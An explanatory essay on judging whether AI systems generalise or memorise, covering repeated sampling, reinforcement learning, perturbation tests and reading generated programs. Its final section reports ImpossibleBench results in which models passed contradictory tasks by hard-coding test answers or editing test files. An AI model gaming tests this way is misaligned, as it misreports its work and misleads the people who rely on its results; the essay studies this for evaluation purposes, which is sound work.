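| Deep Blue | Little | Over 100 million positions a second | Special chips and hand-tuned scoring |
| DeepMind's 2024 chess network | Billions of scored moves | One look at each legal move | Little on the network itself, years of work on Stockfish |
| AlphaCode | 715 GB of code, plus past contests | Up to a million programs per problem | Filtering, grouping and special training techniques |

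On Li and colleagues' validation problems, the best version of AlphaCode solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Each gain of a few points required ten times as many samples. In ten simulated contests on the Codeforces website, AlphaCode placed in the top 54.3% of participants on average.

Li and colleagues also removed or reduced parts of the system, which gives a rough idea of how much each contributed. A smaller version, without the grouping step, solved 21.5% of the problems from 100,000 samples. It solved 10.5% without the public code, 12.4% with only 1,000 samples, and 15.2% without the special training techniques. These changes differ in size, so the results don't rank the three factors, but a report that omitted any of them would have left a large part of the score unexplained.

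AlphaCode's correct solutions shared about as much text with the training data as human solutions did, and most of the shared text was routine code for reading input, so the programs weren't copies. When Li and colleagues rewrote some descriptions to ask for the opposite, the share of samples that solved the original problem fell from 17.1% to 0.1%, so the system was clearly responding to the question rather than guessing blindly. Still, fewer than one program in 100 passed even the printed examples. AlphaCode looks like a very large search guided by weak concepts.

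Later models need far fewer attempts than AlphaCode. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 60% of a set of Codeforces problems within ten attempts. The problems differ from those AlphaCode was tested on and may have been in Gemini's training data, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

The same study shows how engineering can change a score while the number of attempts stays fixed. Jang and colleagues had a model choose a type of algorithm for each problem and rewrite the problem as a story that suited the algorithm. With stories written by Gemini, eight open models solved 28.6% of the Codeforces problems in ten attempts, up from 19.0%. The average rose only from 18.0% to between 22.3% and 23.5% when open models wrote the stories. Part of the larger gain probably came from Gemini's help in choosing the algorithm, which isn't counted in the ten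 attempts.

### Repeated sampling and the need for a verifier

AlphaCode was built for one kind of problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether plain repetition would work more widely. They gave general-purpose models the same prompt up to 10,000 times, with no communication between attempts, on school mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Coverage rose with the number of attempts for nearly every model. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. In many cases the curve roughly followed

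coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b),

with a and b fitted for each model and task.

The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But the 56% counts a bug as fixed if any of the 250 patches passes the benchmark's own grading tests. AlphaCode, by contrast, chose its submissions using only the examples that human contestants could see. A programmer with a new bug often has no test for the right fix, and would have to write one or read through the patches.

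The effect of having no verifier was clearest in mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answer by taking the most common one, scoring the answers with a second network, and combining the two methods. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues had found a similar gap in code. One of their models solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the samples were selected using the tests, but 44.5% when they were selected by the model's confidence.

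Extra attempts also give a faulty verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a test suite accepts 1% of wrong patches, 250 wrong patches have a 92% chance of including one that passes. Li and colleagues estimated that in earlier collections of programming problems, between 30% and 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong, and they reduced this to 4% by adding tests. Faulty tests can also reject correct work. Of the 122 contest problems that Brown and colleagues could check, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

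Guessing may explain some of the mathematics results too. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On contest programming, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia had trained on too little code, which may be true. But guessing could also contribute to the difference, because many MATH answers are small whole numbers and a correct program is much harder to guess. Brown and colleagues also read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to easier problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90%. That is reassuring about Llama, but it doesn't show whether Pythia was guessing.

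The number of attempts is also a poor guide to cost. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. A useful record therefore gives the money spent or computing used as well as the number of attempts, as the ARC puzzle leaderboards discussed later do. These prices and scores are out of date, and newer models do far better on the related SWE-bench Verified, though that benchmark has the faults described earlier.

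### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers can move attempts from test time to training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model samples several answers to each training problem, a verifier marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Chess networks learned in a similar way from the results of earlier searches. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning of this kind gives a model new abilities or only makes it quicker to produce answers it could already reach.

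Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the *base models* they started from. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models usually caught up, and often overtook them, when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as its training on a set of mathematics problems continued.

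| Stage | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps helped about as much on new problems as on problems the model had practised. The next 300 added 16.4 points on practised problems but only 3.2 on new ones, and coverage of new problems fell by 4.4 points. This resembles Sutskever's example of a student who practises for 10,000 hours.

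Lists of the individual problems solved support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a model solved 23 before this kind of training and 20 after it, and only one of the 20 was new. Yue and colleagues found a different result for *distillation*, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Their distilled model scored clearly higher than its base model at every number of attempts.

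The AIME comparison is weaker than it looks, because Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem, and that many random guesses would hit about 19 of the 30 answers on average. To check for this, they removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and found a similar pattern in the rest. They also read the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six hardest problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These numbers are very small. The programming results are better evidence, since passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

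Coverage also did not always shrink. In a comparison of six training algorithms on 500 MATH problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The evidence is stronger that training greatly raised single-attempt scores but hardly raised coverage.

Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) interpret the curves differently, arguing that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. If so, some of the base model's lead at high k comes from right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and losing those answers is an improvement. This explanation applies much more to short numerical answers than to code.

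Other researchers found gains in coverage. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as showing that longer training can increase coverage on synthetic reasoning tasks. It also cites work in which models developed new strategies on extremely hard problems. However, *On the Limits of RLVR* offers a proof that this kind of training mostly keeps a model within the range of answers it could already produce.

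*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains such a limit by noting that training has no success to reinforce when none of a model's samples for a problem is correct. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance on a problem and draws eight samples during training, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, it sees a correct answer less than 1% of the time. It therefore rarely learns from the problems from which it could learn most. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model practises and their order, can help it start learning from them.

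Nguyen and colleagues may have explained much of the disagreement. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on easy problems, hard problems or the full mixture, and measured coverage at 128 attempts on three sets of mathematics problems. Training on easy problems lowered coverage on all three sets, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Training on hard problems raised it by 1.1 and 0.2 points on two sets and lowered it by 0.9 on the third. When they trained on hard problems for four times as long, coverage fell overall but kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve some old ones, and the overall score did not show these changes separately.

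Sorting problems individually is therefore useful. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) takes 256 samples from each model and divides problems into those solved by both models, only by the base model, only by the trained model, or by neither. Chance also affects which group a problem falls into. Suppose a problem has a one-in-256 chance of being solved per sample under both models. Each model then has a 63% chance of solving it at least once, so the problem has a 23% chance of looking forgotten and another 23% chance of looking newly solved, even though neither model is better at it. Running the base model twice would show how many problems switch groups by chance.

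As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problem mostly raises the probability of answers the model could already produce, and that training on hard or unfamiliar problems can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far either result applies to the biggest commercial systems. There is also no sharp line between adding an ability and making an existing one more likely because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve everything with unlimited samples. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a trillion to one in two, the model could technically produce the proof before training, but too rarely to be useful.

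### People also try things and check them

A steep coverage curve shows that a system can sometimes produce a correct answer but can't do so reliably. It does not show that the system lacks ideas. Li and colleagues note that human contestants often debug, fix and rerun a program many times before they submit it. Mathematicians also discard many attempts. We don't usually treat these repeated attempts as evidence that people are guessing.

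The important quantity is how much the ideas narrow the search, and the guessing baseline helps to measure it. A hundred attempts can cover a tenth of the possible three-digit answers but only a negligible share of the possible programs, so a system that produces a working program within a hundred attempts must know a good deal about programming. Some of that knowledge may still be stored solutions rather than general rules, and a coverage curve can't separate the two.

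People also learn from failed attempts. A programmer who sees an error message changes the line that caused it, but Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently, so the 250th attempt was no better informed than the first. An evaluator can test whether a system learns from failure by giving it ten attempts in sequence, with test results after each one, and comparing its score with that of ten independent attempts. If the feedback doesn't improve the score, the system is only resampling. For a fair comparison with people, both sides should have the same example tests and the same limit on submissions. AlphaCode stayed within the submission limit, averaging 2.4 submissions for each contest problem it solved, but it first generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, which no human contestant did.

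## Changing the problem while keeping the idea

A *perturbation test* changes a problem's surface or details without changing the idea needed to solve it, then compares scores on the two versions. It separates systems that can apply the idea from those that have memorised the answers.

### Building the test

The evaluator first decides what must stay fixed, usually the method of solution. For example, the question "Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?" is solved by multiplying and then subtracting. The evaluator can change the name, the numbers, the wording, the size (several kinds of box instead of one) or a convention (counting in base 9). Each kind of change needs its own set of variants, because if a variant changes everything at once, the evaluator can't tell which change caused the system to fail.

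The variants should also be as easy as the originals. Counting the eggs in four boxes of 15 is about as easy as counting them in three boxes of 12, but counting them in 37 boxes of 48 is harder. The best check is to try both versions on people. Two booklets can each contain the originals of half the pairs and the variants of the other half, so that nobody sees both versions of a problem.

The evaluator then compares the results item by item. Suppose a model attempts 200 pairs and answers 90% of the originals and 72% of the variants correctly.

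| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 140 | 40 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 |

*McNemar's test* ignores the 156 pairs with the same result on both versions and looks at the 44 that differ. If the change made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The usual formula gives

(40 − 4)² / (40 + 4) = 29.5,

and chance alone would push this number above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 4 is about one in 59 million. The drop is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 6. A test with only 20 pairs, four lost and none gained, would prove very little, since chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

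A model that lost 60 items and gained 24 would also drop by 18 points, but it would be much less consistent. Running the originals twice shows how many items switch through random sampling alone. The pairs also have to be independent, so 50 variants of one question shouldn't count as 50 separate pairs.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that many developers have used to test models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question exam.

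For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions. The drop from the original questions to the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for some small models, such as Gemma2-9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, and they argue that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

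GSM-Symbolic also points to the spread in scores between versions of the exam, but random slips are enough to explain it. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best exam than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the names and numbers, would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such exams.

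The lower average is better evidence, but all 25 models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have slightly easier numbers than the variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers in a similar range to guard against this.

The most striking result came from adding an irrelevant detail to the questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Every model did worse on questions like this, and Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

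### Small edits that need a new method

Changing only the numbers in a problem won't expose a system that has learned one fixed method for each type of question. An evaluator can instead keep nearly all the words and change the method the problem requires. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two variants of each problem. Both variants changed as few words as possible and had a new answer, but one could still be solved by the original method, while the other needed a different one.

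In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit between the other two, so the answer is 1/36.

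| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The stronger models did almost as well when the problem changed but the method stayed the same, so they were not reproducing stored answers. All of them did much worse when the method changed too. The problems that need a new method are harder by design, so anyone would do somewhat worse on them.

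To estimate how many errors came from reusing the old method, Huang and colleagues read wrong answers to problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised techniques or assumptions. These estimates are rough because the researchers read only 20 errors. When they gave Claude the round-table variant 20 times, it was right ten times, and about three of its ten wrong answers came from treating the variant as the original. A single run could have made it look as if Claude always accounted for the change or never did.

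The results of MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, illustrate reliance on stored cases. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's published training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. When the details changed but the method stayed the same, it solved 7.3% of the training-set variants and 7.8% of the test-set variants.

Huang and colleagues did not let the models run code, because a simple search program could solve many of the problems. An evaluator who wants to allow code can choose numbers too large for such a search, as in some of their variants.

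### Larger puzzles and the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Column addition works for numbers of any length, so making a problem larger should be a good test of whether a system has learned a rule. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known test of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs and n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

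Shojaee and colleagues tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples for each puzzle at each size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size on every puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

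Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. At about ten tokens a move, a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough to write out the moves for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, the models had to ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river under rules about who could be left together. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, and the models had scored zero on those impossible versions. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, but he ran too few trials for a firm result.

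Apple's revised version drops the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But as Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed well before they reached their output limit. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Most models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. But a larger puzzle isn't always harder. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

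A sudden collapse doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, either. A model that has learned the rule perfectly could still fail if it makes a random error on 1% of its moves and one error is enough to spoil the solution.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, miss this point. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They treat abrupt falls as a sign of pattern matching because, they argue, real reasoning should get worse gradually. But their paper also gives the formula behind the table above, and that formula predicts an abrupt fall from a constant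 rate of slips.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the slip explanation more directly. It kept the number of disks at ten, labelled them in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and asked for only the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and a model in which random errors accumulate fitted the curve. That makes slips a plausible explanation, although a good fit doesn't rule out others.

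A constant error rate per move can't explain all of Apple's results. If a model made its first error around move 40 on average, it would make an error on about one move in 40 and finish only 46% of five-disk puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Errors must have become more frequent as the number of disks grew, which would not happen if the models applied the rule equally well at every size.

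An evaluator can measure this by recording the error rate per move as well as the final score. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the strategy and requires both the move and the resulting position, so an evaluator can distinguish choosing the wrong move from losing track of the disks. It also includes a version in which the model sees only the current position and makes one move. If a model is as accurate with 12 disks as with five in that version, it can apply the rule, and its failures over the full sequence come from losing track of the disks.

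### Changed conventions

In base 9, 14 + 25 is 40. The units add up to nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands carrying can adjust, but a memorised list of base-10 sums is no help.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks of this kind and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on them. The tasks included adding in base 9, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and writing programs in "ThonPy", an invented version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. A model might fail a task only because it misread the instruction, so each task came with a simple comprehension check. For base 9, the model had to give the number that comes after a given one.

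Models did consistently worse under the unfamiliar convention, even when they passed the check. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But the models usually did better than chance, and those that did better under the normal convention usually did better under the unfamiliar one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

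A system that is told to add in base 9 but adds in base 10 will still get about 24% of random two-digit base-9 sums right, because the two bases give the same answer when no column adds up to nine or more. An evaluator should therefore use sums where the answers differ.

The new convention may also make the task harder. Base-9 answers are slightly longer on average, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it. Wu and colleagues expect people could adapt given enough time, but they didn't test any people.

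### Rewritten code and unfamiliar languages

Code is well suited to perturbation tests because an evaluator can run the original and the variant and check that they do the same thing. These two functions both add up a list:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s += p
    return s

def f(a):
    i, q = 0, 0
    while i < len(a):
        q = q + a[i]
        i += 1
    return q
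```

The second version has new names and a different kind of loop. A model that follows what the code does should predict the same output for both versions. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miceli-Barone and others, which found that GPT-3 and related models were fragile to swapped names in a program.

Names also carry information, though. A reader can guess what `total(prices)` is for but not `f(a)`, so a human programmer would slow down too. Using other sensible names is a fairer test than using random letters. It also helps to include new code as a control group. When Chen and colleagues disguised the SWE-bench projects, scores fell only on tasks older than the models, so the disguise had not simply made the code harder to read.

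Switching to an unfamiliar programming language is a much larger change. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) set 80 short programming problems in five *esoteric* languages, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single character. Python has at least 340 times as many public projects as any of the five. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language. Giving models three worked examples added at most 0.8 percentage points on average, and a paired test found no reliable gain. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised GPT-5.4's average only from 1.5% to 2.5%.

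In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote programs that the interpreter could read, and more of the failures came from faulty logic than from faulty syntax. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before the program started.

By June the results were very different. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested *agents*, models that can edit files and run programs, on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could run unlimited tests on their code and had three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. All six agents in the study had scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so their scores varied far more in the unfamiliar languages than on the familiar test.

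The two best agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it by hand, and reused the parts from one problem to the next. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64.

They then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents, as written advice or as a library of helper code that contained no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

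| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |

Telling the weaker agents the idea wasn't enough, so they must have lacked the skill to turn it into working code. Extra test runs, which allowed more trial and error, helped Opus but left Haiku near the bottom.

Whether GPT-5.4's 99.7% counts as conceptual generalisation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Building a translator from Python is a general solution that a good engineer might also choose, but it turns an unfamiliar task back into a familiar one. The score with the translator banned better measures how well the agent works in the new language. But Brainfuck is so awkward that most human programmers would also do far worse in it than in Python, so the drop from Python to Brainfuck can't be read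 as a measure of missing concepts.

### Ruling out other causes of a drop

The variants may involve harder arithmetic, which the evaluator can check by setting the sums without the story. They may also be longer, in which case the evaluator can add a harmless sentence to the originals to match their length. If the new wording could have two meanings, the evaluator can state the intended one.

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) used controls like these on 12 models in October 2026. Each question gave the load on a steel beam or the speed of a spinning disk and asked for several engineering quantities. In half of the questions, the load or speed was more than the part could survive, so one of the quantities did not exist and the right response was to say so.

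Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 38 impossible designs in the main test. Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 of the possible beams but rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones. It seems to have applied a method without checking whether it fit, as in the round-table problem.

Opus 5 found the breaking point accurately in all ten separate questions about it, so poor calculation was not the reason. Ambiguity was a more serious possibility, because the questions didn't say which of two beam sections set the strength at a support. Under the more generous reading, all but six of the impossible beams became possible. When Yang and Wang stated the rule and tried again, Opus 5 still rejected only four of 20 beams.

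The format of the answer mattered much more. Each reply carried a single label, "solved" or "cannot solve", for four quantities, three of which still had valid answers. In some replies, the model stated that the load was beyond the limit but still gave the label "solved". When Yang and Wang took a new set of designs and asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible ones and wrongly rejected none of the others. The model had the concept, since it could recognise an impossible design, but it often failed to act on that recognition in a full answer. This fault is still dangerous for an engineer whose software reads only the label.

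People make careless mistakes too. A child who has never seen a school problem with a useless number may well subtract the five small kiwis. Suppose people's scores fall by 8 points on the 200 variants from the start of this section, while the model's fall by 18. The 8-point drop suggests that the variants are harder for everyone, so only the model's extra 10 points suggest that it depends more than people do on the familiar version.

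## Reading the solution: a general program or a list of cases

The tests described so far infer a system's method from its answers. When the task is to write a program, the answer is the method itself, so an evaluator can read it, run it on any input and measure its length.

### Four ways to write Roman numerals

Suppose an examiner asks for a program that converts whole numbers from 1 to 3,999 into Roman numerals, and supplies five tests: 4, 9, 58, 1994 and 3999. This program passes all five:

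```python
def roman(n):
    if n == 4: return "IV"
    if n == 9: return "IX"
    if n == 58: return "LVIII"
    if n == 1994: return "MCMXCIV"
    if n == 3999: return "MMMCMXCIX"
```

A longer program could store all 3,999 numerals in a table and look up the one it needs. A *greedy* program instead takes the largest symbol that fits, subtracts its value and repeats:

```python
PAIRS = [(1000, "M"), (900, "CM"), (500, "D"), (400, "CD"),
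         (100, "C"), (90, "XC"), (50, "L"), (40, "XL"),
         (10, "X"), (9, "IX"), (5, "V"), (4, "IV"), (1, "I")]

def roman(n):
    out = ""
    for value, symbol in PAIRS:
        while n >= value:
            out += symbol
            n -= value
    return out
```

For 1994 it writes M, which leaves 994, then CM, which leaves 94, then XC, which leaves 4, and finally IV.

If the examiner tries 100 random numbers from the range, the program that lists the visible tests will most likely fail on all of them. The full table and the greedy rule will both pass, as they would on every number up to 3,999, so the examiner can't distinguish them with hidden tests from that range.

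The two solutions can be told apart by their length. The greedy program is about 330 characters long, while the numerals in the full table add up to 30,000 letters. They also differ in how much has to be edited when the examiner asks for a change. Extending the range to 8,999 requires a symbol for 5,000, which is a V with a bar over it. The greedy program then needs two new entries at the front of its list, for 5,000 and 4,000, while the table needs 5,000 new entries. Clocks often show 4 as IIII, and to follow that convention the program needs one entry deleted, while the table needs changes to all 400 numerals that end in IV.

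A program that looks everything up can still be general. It could store nine numerals for the units, nine for the tens, nine for the hundreds and three for the thousands, and join the ones each number needs. This resembles Levesque's Book C, which gives a method for adding long lists of numbers by looking up one pair at a time.

| Program | Entries | Random hidden tests | To reach 8,999 | To write 4 as IIII |
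|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests only | 5 | Fails nearly all | One entry per new test | 2 edits |
| Full table | 3,999 | Passes all | 5,000 new entries | 400 edits |
| Lists for each digit | 30 | Passes all | 5 new entries | 1 edit |
| Greedy rule | 13 | Passes all | 2 new entries | 1 deletion |

All this describes the program, and may not be true of the system that wrote it. A system might have produced the full table by running the greedy rule 3,999 times, in which case it had the rule. A model could also have memorised the greedy program from a textbook, because Roman numerals are a common programming exercise. An unusual change request helps to detect memorisation, because a textbook is less likely to contain the answer.

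### Checking a program in practice

An evaluator can start with hidden tests from the same range as the visible ones. A much lower score on the hidden tests suggests that the program is a list of cases, but a small hidden set will miss some faults. For example, if the greedy Roman numeral program lacks its entry for 900, it writes DCD instead of CM and gets 400 of the 3,999 numbers wrong. Twenty random tests would miss this fault about 12% of the time.

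For Roman numerals, the examiner can check every number against a trusted converter. Most programs have too many possible inputs for that, so the next step is to generate tests automatically. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that uses a language model to suggest inputs and then alters them to make many more. Its developers applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that was then a standard test. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), this made the test suite 81 times as large and lowered pass@k by 13.6 to 15.3% on average. The models are long out of date, but wrong programs had plainly been passing the original tests. However, failing an extra test doesn't show whether a program is a list of cases, because a good general rule that misses one case fails too.

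Reading the code helps to find lists of cases. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, searches for chains of conditions that match the exact test inputs, then changes those inputs slightly. If a program converts 1994 but not 1995, it is a list. A program can also match other features of a test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts code that depends on the names of test files or on the strings a test expects, and *TestJack* adds code that checks whether it is running inside a test.

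The evaluator can then compare the program's length with the range it covers, for example by repeating the task with 5, 50 and 500 visible tests. A list of cases grows with the number of tests, whereas a general program should stay about the same length.

The evaluator makes the change request last, after the system has submitted its program, so that the system can't prepare for it. To compare the programs rather than their authors, the evaluator should have the same programmer or model make the change to every program. The evaluator should read the edits as well as count them, because a model can generate 5,000 table entries in seconds.

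### Hard-coded answers

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that leading models fairly often wrote code like the program that lists the visible tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and altered the tests so that they contradicted the task description. For a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might require that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a program could pass only by breaking the rules, for example with a line that returns "False" whenever the input is 7.

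The researchers made SWE-bench tasks impossible by changing one expected value in each, and GPT-5 still passed 76% of them. It passed only 2.9% of contest problems with the same kind of change. OpenAI's models usually passed the SWE-bench tasks by special-casing the tests, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder usually edited the test files.

GPT-5's pass rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On contest problems with two contradictory tests, the rate was as high as 92% with loose instructions, but 1% when the prompt told the model to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the description and passed every test. No program could do both, so satisfying only half of the request was understandable. But the rate stayed above 85% when the prompt mentioned only the description. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving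 GPT-5 a way to ask for human help lowered its pass rate from 54% to 9%.

A sentence in the prompt doesn't change a model's abilities that much. Hard-coded answers are strong evidence that the program lacks the rule, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated hard-coding but also lowered scores on the ordinary, solvable tasks.

More recent models do this too, and on larger programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 projects that ranged from a small file reader to an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them in ways the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden test might also group the rows and filter the result.

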